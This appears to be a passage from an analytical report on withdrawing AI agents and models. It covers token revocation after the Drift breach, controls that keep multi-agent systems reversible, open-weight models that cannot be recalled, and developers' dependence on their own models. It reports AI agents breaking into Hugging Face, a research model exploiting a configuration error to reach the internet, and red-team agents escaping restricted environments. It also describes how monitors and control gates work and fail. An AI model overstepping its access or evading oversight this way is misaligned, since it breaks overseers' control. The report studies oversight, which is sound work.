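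Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published the most detailed timeline of any victim. Combined with Google's dates, it gives these intervals:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First known theft to revocation of the Salesforce tokens | 12 days |
| First known misuse of the email tokens to their revocation | About 19 days |
| Thieves' first login at Cloudflare to revocation | 8 days |
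| Revocation to Cloudflare learning of the theft | 3 days |
| Thieves' export of Cloudflare's support cases | 3 minutes 22 seconds |

The export took place on 17 August, and Cloudflare saw no activity from the thieves after that day. Google reported that the attacks stopped once Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked access, but the thieves had apparently finished at Cloudflare three days earlier. Faster revocation would have helped only if somebody had noticed the thieves during the five days they spent looking around. Short token lifetimes would not have helped much, since even an hour is long enough for 17 such exports. A limit on how much data a chatbot may copy at once could have helped more.

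Cloudflare's customers had also pasted keys and passwords into their support messages. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which would keep working even if Drift's were revoked. It replaced all of them and found no sign that anyone had misused them. Customers had to cancel any keys to other companies' services themselves.

Restoring the connections took longer than cutting them. Salesforce blocked Drift entirely on 28 August and kept it disabled when it later reconnected Salesloft's other products, as Salesforce Ben reported. Salesloft said in a status notice, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), that it would help each customer reconcile its data before turning synchronisation back on. It marked the incident resolved on 29 October, 70 days after the revocation, though the connection was working again before then. Salesloft later announced that it would gradually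 retire Drift in favour of another company's AI agents.

### Standards for revoking an agent's access

In its February 2026 concept paper, NIST was still asking the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper lists existing standards that might help, including SCIM and SPIFFE. SCIM automates creating and removing accounts across many systems, so an administrator could use it to remove an agent from all of them at once. SPIFFE gives each running program its own cryptographic identity, which makes it easier to tell agents apart.

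The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, is responsible for two others, OpenID Connect and AuthZEN. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to establish who is logging in. NIST's August post also mentions AuthZEN, which lets a service check with a separate policy system before allowing a request, according to @IT. If the hospital's calendar did this for every request, the administrator could block an agent in the policy system without waiting for its token to expire.

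Most of this technology predates AI agents. In the August post, NIST says many of the problems have existed in identity management for decades. For short-lived agents, it recommends equally short-lived credentials that grant only the access the task requires.

In September, NIST (2026) released final guidelines on protecting tokens, written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They cover token lifetimes and revocation, and divide the work between cloud providers and customers. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) explains that providers should protect the keys used to sign tokens, while customers review permissions. Both have to cooperate to revoke access after a theft, which could have helped PagerDuty and Cloudflare three days before the release.

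In October, the NIST blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three co-authors (2026), set out ten principles for agents. Under these principles, agents should have their own identities, traceable to whoever launched them, and their access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

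Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his colleagues begin such a project. The concept paper drew about 650 responses, and more of the respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to write new ones, as Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports. The project plans a practical guide with worked examples. In mid-November its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

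The February paper left out agents from untrusted outside sources because companies have more control over their own. Starting with companies' own agents is sensible, but it postpones cases like the taxi firm's key, which the hospital depends on somebody else to cancel.

### When revoking one permission is not enough

Revoking one agent's token stops that agent from ordering taxis, but another agent may still be able to order them. When many agents learn and share work, an administrator may not know which permission to revoke. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, November 2026) proposes a definition of control for such groups. Under its definition, a multi-agent system is reversible if an authorised supervisor can withdraw something the agents do collectively, keep it withdrawn while they adapt, and later restore useful cooperation based on fresh evidence and authority.

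In one example, AI agents run a delivery company. Planners produce routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every delivery needs a new route, so the supervisor can stop deliveries to a region by withholding its routes. Over time, the checkers learn to save verified routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. Deliveries speed up, and every agent stays within its role. But when the supervisor next withholds new routes for a region, vehicles still go there because the dispatchers can reuse saved ones.

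The company could have prevented this by adding a second control before the first stopped working. Han and Boyle suggest a gate that sends out a vehicle only when there is a current authorisation for its region. The checkers can then keep their old routes, because those routes can't move a vehicle without an authorisation.

To define this precisely, they call the system's history and current state h, and the set of measures the supervisor is authorised to take 𝒥(h). Each measure J has a risk, the highest probability that the forbidden effect still occurs within a set period, given the ways in which the agents might adapt. It also has a service level, meaning how much useful work continues. With a maximum risk ε and a minimum service level u, the measures that work are

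$$\mathcal{F}_h = \{J \in \mathcal{J}(h) : \text{Risk}_h(J) \le \epsilon,\ \text{Service}_h(J) \ge u\}$$

The supervisor keeps control as long as this set contains at least one measure after every change to the system. Suppose the company will accept a 5 per cent risk of a delivery into a closed region and wants at least 80 per cent of its other deliveries to continue. With invented figures, its choices might be:

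| Measure | Risk before learning | Risk after learning | Other deliveries that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 2% | 60% | 90% |
| Require authorisation at the gate | 1% | 1% | 85% |
| Stop all vehicles | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Withholding routes is enough until the agents learn. After that, only the gate meets both the risk limit and the minimum service level. A company that has not built a gate must either accept deliveries into the closed region or stop all its vehicles, which always meets the risk limit but never a minimum service level above zero. A hospital whose secretaries have left faces much the same choice if it can stop one agent only by switching off all of them.

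Han and Boyle propose that companies record what each control blocks, what it assumes and which changes should trigger a new test. For the gate, one such change would be giving a dispatcher permission to delegate its authority. They also suggest separating the right to restrict agents from the right to restore them, because stopping an agent requires less evidence than restarting it. The Drift case fits this suggestion, since Salesforce could block the chatbot on suspicion but had reason to wait for the investigators before reconnecting anything.

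The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Han and Boyle's main addition is to repeat the test whenever the agents change, even if performance looks normal and nobody has broken a rule. The gate itself could be called ordinary access control, since security engineers already know that every request should pass through a checkpoint and that permissions should be revocable. Han and Boyle admit that the hard part is finding the gap beforehand, and that a gate is easy to add once the gap is known. The risk figure also covers only the adaptations that somebody thought to include, and some harm will remain even if the control works.

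Someone must also choose ε and u, and the people who gain from faster deliveries may not bear the risk. The problem is hardest when the agents belong to several organisations, because no single administrator controls every copy of an agent or every system it can act in.

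## Models whose weights have been released

An administrator can stop an agent by cancelling its credentials, but nobody needs credentials to run a model they have downloaded. Once the hospital's research group has the weights on its own server, it can use the model without an account or an internet connection. The developer can delete its own copy and offer new users a stricter licence, but it cannot access the hospital's copy or make the researchers install a fix. Even the shutdown duty in SB 1047 would have covered only the copies a developer controlled.

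The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a section headed "Sharing model weights is irreversible". Developers cannot recall a released file, but the number of people using it can still fall, and some measures speed up that decline.

### From removing a web page to ending use

When people say that a company has "taken down" an open-weight model, they usually mean that it has removed the page from which others downloaded it. That is one of four possible steps:

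| Step | Who can take it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the listing | The developer, or the site that stores the files | Use of copies already downloaded, and downloads from other sites |
| Stop convenient hosting | Each company that runs the model for customers | Use by anyone with a suitable computer |
| Make use illegal | A government, within its own territory | Use in secret or abroad |
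| End use | Everyone who holds a copy | Nothing |

Removing the listing would make it harder for a second hospital to get the model. If hosting companies also dropped the model, a clinic without its own server would lose access. After a legal ban, the research group would probably delete its copy, but a fraudster who uses the model to write emails would ignore the ban. Each step mostly removes users who have little reason to resist it, so the remaining users are increasingly those with the strongest reasons to keep the model.

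Partial steps can still be worthwhile. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face significantly hinders many casual malicious users.

The weights of DeepSeek's models remained available after some governments banned the Chinese developer's chat app. That may be acceptable to a government worried about the app sending users' data to China, because a copy of the model on a local server need not send anything to DeepSeek. But banning the app does little to address worries about what the model can do.

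### What download counts measure

Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open models. It held 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). Researchers mostly measure a model's spread by its downloads there, although downloads are a poor measure of how many people use it.

Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models in *The ATOM Report* and explain that a download is any request to the servers that store a model's files. A company that downloads a model once and provides it to 10,000 staff therefore counts as one download, while a test program that fetches the same model every night counts as 365 a year, even if nobody uses the output. The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, and nobody knows how many people or companies that represents.

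Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had access to Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, so they could remove some of the noise in download counts. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Old models still seemed implausibly popular because outdated software keeps loading them automatically, so for many of their results they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

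That last filter gives a fairer picture of which models are popular, but it hides how many people still use an old model, which is what a regulator would most want to know after a withdrawal. The data also cover only models that were still public when Longpre and colleagues collected the data. If a developer deletes a model, its earlier downloads disappear from the study, so nobody can use the data to compare use before and after the deletion.

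### Derivatives of a model

Many people who run an open model never download the developer's file. Some use a fine-tuned version. Others use a merged model, which combines the weights of two or more models, or a compressed one, which stores each weight less precisely to fit on a smaller computer. A distilled model is a new model trained on the outputs of an old one, and it may contain none of the old model's weights.

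A site can find exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this method misses all the derivatives.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the labels on 1.86 million Hugging Face models to draw their family trees. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 147 members over five generations. To withdraw the whole family, somebody would have to find every member, and many were made by developers with no connection to IBM. The true number is probably higher, because the labels are voluntary and don't cover private copies.

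Licences also change as models pass from one developer to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98 per cent of 320,065 cases. Most of the changes were to less restrictive terms, and some apparently violated the parent's licence. If a developer relies on its licence to forbid a harmful use, people using a derivative may never have seen the prohibition.

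Companies and volunteer groups that repackage other people's models also make released models harder to withdraw. Longpre and colleagues found that three of these repackagers accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. People could still download the repackaged copies even if the original developer removed its own page.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes adding up the downloads of a model and all its descendants. The total would better indicate how far a withdrawal would have to reach, but deleted models leave gaps in the record of which models descend from which. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80 per cent of fine-tuned versions. A regulator could therefore watch a few dozen model families closely, but might miss a dangerous model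 that is not popular.

### Microsoft's few hours with WizardLM-2

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours. In a 16 April post reproduced by Android Authority, the developers apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people who had downloaded the model before its deletion uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

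At least one company, OctoAI, was also running the model for others. It had put the model online just before Microsoft withdrew it, and was still inviting people to try it afterwards. WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, so anyone with the right data and computers could have made something similar even if every copy had been deleted.

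Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 because it was untested, not because it had been found dangerous, so people had little reason to respect the deletion. They might have respected it if Microsoft had announced that the model could help someone make a weapon, but then anyone who wanted a weapon would have learned which file to look for.

### How copies multiply with delay

Suppose people download a new model 200 times an hour, and one downloader in 500 would publish it again if the developer removed it. If D people have downloaded the model and each would republish it with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

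$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^D$$

| Delay before removal | Copies downloaded | Expected re-uploads | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 hour | 200 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 6 hours | 1,200 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 24 hours | 4,800 | 9.6 | 99.99% |

The developer would have to remove the model within about eight minutes to keep the chance of a re-upload below 5 per cent. Once someone re-uploads the model, anyone can download it, and the number of copies starts growing again.

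In practice, the download rate changes over time. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest model families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A one-day delay may matter much less in a quiet first week than later, when downloads are coming quickly.

News of a removal may also make people more willing to republish models. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models made to imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short period before removing the models. According to 404 Media, users organised to save the models and publish them on Hugging Face, and somebody wrote software to transfer them in batches. Advance notice helps customers of a hosted service prepare a fallback, but here it helped people make copies.

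### Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, its 2022 image generator, from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, after people had been copying and adapting it for almost two years. Researchers at Stanford had called it the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", and it could produce images of child sexual abuse. But Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

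Some software stopped working because it looked for files at Runway's old address. dn6, a Hugging Face user, explained the next day that programs with a saved copy of Runway's files should still work and that others could point to a different copy. When aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for access to the missing page, another user replied with the address of a replacement. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file with the same hash as Runway's. Another mirror, described in flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still on Hugging Face in August 2026.

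These mirrors were widely downloaded. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues found that "stable-diffusion-v1-5" had 2.4 per cent of downloads and "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" had 1.1 per cent, which put both in the top ten. If these are re-uploads of Runway's model, as their names suggest, then copies of a deleted model together had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, which was first on the list with 2.8 per cent. Some of these downloads may be programs fetching settings, so they don't prove that people used Stable Diffusion more than DeepSeek.

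For most users the withdrawal loss was probably close to zero, because they could fall back on the same model at another address. Hugging Face could have reduced use further by removing the mirrors, since a known hash makes exact copies easy to find.

### Withdrawing the training data

Removing a dataset has even less effect on the models trained on it. LAION, a non-profit, compiled a large collection of images that developers used to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of Stanford reported that the collection included child abuse images. LAION released a cleaned version the following August, but this did not change the models already trained on the old one. Thiel praised the new version but told ABC News that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" still able to produce such images.

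A researcher could measure how much a withdrawn dataset is still used by counting later papers and models that name it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports that a third of 172 biomedical papers citing Claude Sonnet 3.5, a hosted model, appeared after Anthropic had retired it. The researchers who wrote those later papers had presumably finished their work while the model was still available and then waited for a journal to publish it. A count of papers that name a withdrawn dataset would have to allow for the same delay.

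### Waiting for a model to become obsolete

If nobody can remove all the copies of a model, its users may still abandon it for something better. One measure of how quickly this happens is the time a model's use stays above half its peak. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, calls this a model's lifespan. If u(τ) is a model's use at age τ, and use stays at or above half its peak from age τ⁻ to age τ⁺, then

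$$\ell = \tau^{+} - \tau^{-}, \qquad u(\tau) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\max} \text{ for } \tau^{-} \le \tau \le \tau^{+}$$

Trišović applied the measure to 62 language models, open and closed, by classifying citations in more than 108,000 papers to separate use from background mentions. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, compared with a year and a half for those released in 2023. Lifespan fell by 23 per cent with each later release year, so if a model from 2020 had a lifespan of four years, one from 2023 would have a lifespan of about 1.8 years. Release year was a better predictor of lifespan than whether the weights were open.

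This evidence is weakest for the newest models. The data end in 2025, and Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, so a 2023 model that will be used for many more years would have been excluded. The result held when she required models to be older, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

How quickly a model falls out of use also depends on the kind of user. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later, according to Lambert and Brand. Their data include only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that Meta's Llama models had dropped out of the top ten. Developers were still basing about a tenth of new derivatives on Llama.

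*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects that use open models. The models changed in 406 of 2,814 cases, about a third as often as ordinary software libraries. Developers also tended to add new models without removing the old ones.

*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracks servers that anyone can reach over the internet and that use Ollama, a program people use to run open models themselves. Half of the 26,087 model names appeared on 18 days or fewer in a year, but llama3 and mistral, both old by then, appeared on 360 of 362 days. A name counts for a day if at least one server reports it, so the figures show that somebody still had these models, but not how many people did.

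A model can lose nearly all its users without becoming much safer. Suppose a million people use an open model, 200 of them for fraud, and the number of honest users halves every year. After five years about 31,000 honest users remain, a fall of 97 per cent. If newer models refuse to help with fraud, all 200 fraudsters may still use the old one. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, kept its appeal as it aged because its weak filters made it useful to people whom newer models would have refused.

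Better defences can make a model's ability less dangerous even if copies of its weights remain. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. If browser makers delivered fixes on the day they published them, every copy of GLM-5.3 would lose much of this advantage. No comparable update would protect people from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

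### How far open models lag behind

Open models also limit what withdrawing a hosted model can achieve. If a government forces a provider to withdraw a model because of a dangerous ability, the benefit may last only until an open model has the same ability.

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index. The gap is somewhat larger in cybersecurity, where Epoch put it at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

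Six months can be valuable if software companies use them to repair the flaws that a withdrawn model could find, but much less so if everyone waits for the model to come back.

Even after an open model catches up, few people may be able to run it at first. The largest models need data-centre computers, and cloud companies can refuse to run them. Smaller models can run without cloud companies, and half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with no more than about 400 million weights. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. Cloud companies may therefore be able to restrict access to a new ability for about a year.

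### Protection from withdrawal

Users who fear losing a model benefit from the permanence of open weights. The study of biomedical publications counted 8,931 mentions of AI models. In 41.6 per cent of them, the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication. Once a model is retired, other scientists can't repeat the work with it unless the provider brings it back. Only 12 per cent of the mentions were of open-weight models, which anyone with a saved copy and a suitable computer could still run.

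The hospital's research group might also be able to help if the provider shut down overnight. Its copy of the model could start drafting discharge letters within days, provided that doctors had already tested it and the server could handle 200 letters a day.

Open models can also help in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. He doesn't want developers to release dangerous capabilities openly.

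Delangue's company depends on people sharing open models, but its use of GLM-5.2 is a real example of the benefit. Papadatos has the stronger argument about the most dangerous abilities, because a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back. For a model that drafts letters, the hospital's need for a dependable fallback probably matters more.

Escrow is a possible compromise for models that are too risky to publish. Software companies sometimes leave their source code with an escrow agent, a third party that gives it to customers if the company fails. An AI developer could do the same with its weights. A hospital that uses the model would have some protection if the developer went bankrupt, and until the agent released a copy, the developer would know where the weights were supposed to be. Escrow would not help outside researchers who want to study the model now, and it would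 create another copy that thieves could steal.

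## AI developers' dependence on their own models

An AI developer should find it easier than a hospital to stop using one of its models, because it usually has the weights of its earlier models, computers to run them on and the engineers who trained them. But developers are also among the heaviest users of their own products. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in its newest model may need that model to trace the fault, write the fix, monitor other models and help build the replacement.

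### How one model helps to build the next

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most of this work as it stood in mid-2026. Simplified, it runs in a loop:

1. Engineers set a goal, and the current model writes most of the code for the company's tools and training systems.
2. An automated reviewer, also Claude, reads each proposed change and looks for bugs before the change goes in.
3. The model runs experiments and repairs training jobs. When an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.
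4. AI monitors check what the agents are doing and pass a few cases to people.
5. A new model comes out of training and takes over the earlier steps.

Suppose a developer learns that its newest model sometimes leaves security holes in the code it writes. The developer can stop the model within minutes, but the code it has already written keeps running. If the model wrote 10 million lines in the past year and an engineer can check 400 lines an hour, checking it all would take 25,000 hours, or about four weeks for 150 engineers.

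An AI reviewer would be much faster than a human one, but it might overlook the same faults as the model that wrote the code. Anthropic calculated that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. Anthropic says its engineers wrote that code, so the reviewer could do worse on code written by a model with the same blind spots.

Monitoring would be even harder to hand back to people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitor at Anthropic checks every agent action before it happens. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. If people had to read all 100,000 at ten minutes each, Anthropic would need more than 400 full-time readers.

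If a developer stopped its AI agents when it withdrew a model, it would not need anything to monitor them. Withdrawal is harder when the fault is in the model that monitors the agents. The developer then has to stop the agents as well, find another monitor or let the agents work unmonitored.

### Shares of code and research

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers production code that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. It may be too low, because the tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have quoted 90 per cent or more, but that includes scripts and experiments. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of 90 per cent.

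Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research as well as coding tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 the model does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

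Like other delegated work, tasks at AL4 would be the most likely to stop if Claude disappeared. But the index is a rough guide, which Anthropic built from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work has its own risks.

The lack of any work at AL5 also offers little reassurance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an Anthropic risk report, objects that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A developer could therefore come to depend heavily on a model that still needs supervision.

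*Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

That figure counts an eight-hour agent run as a day even if the agent fails. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

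### From a share of code to a loss

These shares don't measure how much output a developer would lose without AI. Suppose that before AI, an engineer spent 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 24 deciding what to build, reviewing and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the same work takes 2 + 24 = 26 hours, so the engineer gets about 1.5 times as much done. Losing AI would then reduce output by 35 per cent, even if the model had been writing every line of code.

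However fast the model writes code, the loss from withdrawing it can't exceed the share of working time that coding took before AI, which is 40 per cent here. This limit assumes that the engineer can return to the old way of working. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, but somebody still has to maintain the code. Without AI, maintenance alone could take more hours than coding did before.

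Anthropic's staff believe they would lose much more than 35 per cent of their output without AI. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which implies a loss of about 75 per cent. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR warns that answers to such surveys are hard to calibrate.

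Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests a smaller loss. The time that returning developers saved in METR's second trial implies that removing AI would reduce output by about a fifth, though the estimate of time saved is uncertain. The rise in releases in the study of more than 100,000 programmers implies about the same reduction. OpenAI also expects its overall research progress to be slower than its figures for code and experiments suggest.

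These outside figures may be too low for an AI developer, whose staff get new models first and have more experience using them than most people. The survey figure is probably too high. A range from a fifth to three-quarters is too wide to plan with, and the only way to narrow it much is to take the models away.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI restricted its own work several times in 2026, beginning after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Most of the restrictions affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a score determines how its weights change.

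| Restriction | What OpenAI stopped | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | The service in which models ran code during training, and research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A restricted service returned "fairly quickly"; OpenAI then reviewed other work case by case |
| Two weeks after the July attack | RL training of the latest models intended for release | After two weeks for some work; the largest run waited until 28 August |
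| From 7 August | Work with Astra, its newest model, outside high-security research environments | In stages; some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| From 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October |

The two-week pause is little evidence of whether OpenAI could work without its models, because the company paused only the training of new ones. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), other research and work on customer products continued. Researchers apparently kept their coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at OpenAI's public prices. Among researchers who ran experiments, the number per person reached a record that month.

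The restriction on Astra comes closer to testing substitution. In the following week, the computing allocated to RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

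That would be a substitutability of 85 per cent within a week if computing time were the output that mattered. But researchers may have moved to experiments they valued less, and OpenAI has not reported how much the work on other models achieved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but does not quantify them. It does report that continuing monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the model use being monitored.

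OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed its largest training run longer than the rest because it first wanted higher safety and security standards for the place where the training would happen. It was therefore holding back future versions of Astra while preparing to release the current one.

The September pause is the best test because it covered internal use. It began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed both RL training and "internal inference of our frontier models" (running the models, as opposed to training them) on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the configuration incident to 2 September. This may be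 a slip for 20 September, the date an 11-day pause implies.

The eleven-day pause included eight working days. If a research team's output fell by 35 per cent, like that of the engineer in the example, it lost 2.8 days of work. OpenAI has not published the real figure or said which older models its staff could use during the pause.

OpenAI still needed AI to end the pause. To test its repaired defences, it had teams of agents try to break out of restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these before restarting its training.

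The reports do not identify the models behind those agents. If the agents ran on the paused models, OpenAI made an exception for the work it needed most. If they ran on older models, those models were good enough for a demanding security job, which would be encouraging for a developer that had to roll back.

### Going back to an older model

Developers may be able to roll back to an old model more easily than any of their customers. A developer can run the old model without signing a contract or waiting for a reseller, and stopping the new model frees computers to run it on. Its engineers know how the old model behaves. Most of them also wrote code by hand until recently, whereas the hospital's secretaries have left.

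On its face, the June order against Fable covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too, but they could have kept working with Opus 4.8.

A developer loses more capability in a rollback when its models have been improving quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Going back six months could mean returning to a success rate of about 26 per cent. An engineer could often still finish the job by correcting the model, so the main loss would be the engineer's time. The comparison is uncertain because Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded and the mix of tasks changed from month to month.

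The difference between newer and older models looks smaller for judgement. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest a better next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64 per cent of the time. Because of how the moments were picked, neither figure means that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff. Another AI model also judged the answers. Still, a researcher who lost the newer model and went back to the older one would lose fairly little of this kind of advice.

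The staff's dependence is harder to assess. One Anthropic employee said it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself". As with doctors, a gap in practice probably matters less for experienced staff than for someone hired in 2026, who may never have worked on the company's systems without Claude.

The ways staff get help from each other are also changing. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at sessions where several teams helped researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help have also declined. Anthropic found that some of its own staff worked less with colleagues as they worked more with AI. These habits would be easy to restore, but a developer would need them most in the first days after it withdrew a model.

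A developer could probably replace one model with its predecessor and keep working, provided that the predecessor doesn't have the same fault. It is much less certain that a developer could keep working if it had to stop a whole family of models. OpenAI had other models to run when it restricted Astra, and no developer has reported doing its research without any.

Losing access to a model might affect safety teams more than others. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12 per cent of the computing for AI-driven research. By that measure, safety research relied on AI-driven work about twice as much as the company's research as a whole. Anthropic cautions that computing is an imperfect measure, since some safety research needs a lot of human time and little computing.

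### What an outsider could check

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could run a drill in which they take the newest model away from a random half of the research teams for two weeks and compare those teams' finished work with that of the other teams. If 50 people each lost a fifth of their output over ten working days, the company would lose 100 person-days of work. A shorter drill without any AI would test the staff and their records. Either drill should include the teams that respond to incidents, ideally with a staged failure for them to investigate.

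The evaluators should also find out which models do the safety monitoring. At Anthropic, people review 50 cases a week, or 0.05 per cent of the transcripts flagged for further review. Models decide the rest, so it matters whether the deciding model comes from the same family as the agent it is judging. Evaluators could hide known violations in old transcripts and count how many a model from the same family, a rival's model and a person each catch. If the related model misses many more, the company needs to replace it with an unrelated monitor before looking for a more capable one.

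The time to restore earlier tools should be measured separately, because having the old weights doesn't mean that staff can use them. Engineers may have to load the old model, give it access to the code and adapt prompts and software written for its successor. The measurement should start at the decision to withdraw and end when staff can complete a set list of tasks, including a security investigation.

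OpenAI has published targets for how quickly it should pause worrying activity, but not for how quickly researchers should be working again with older tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting the activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI meets both targets, the pause comes within an hour of detection.

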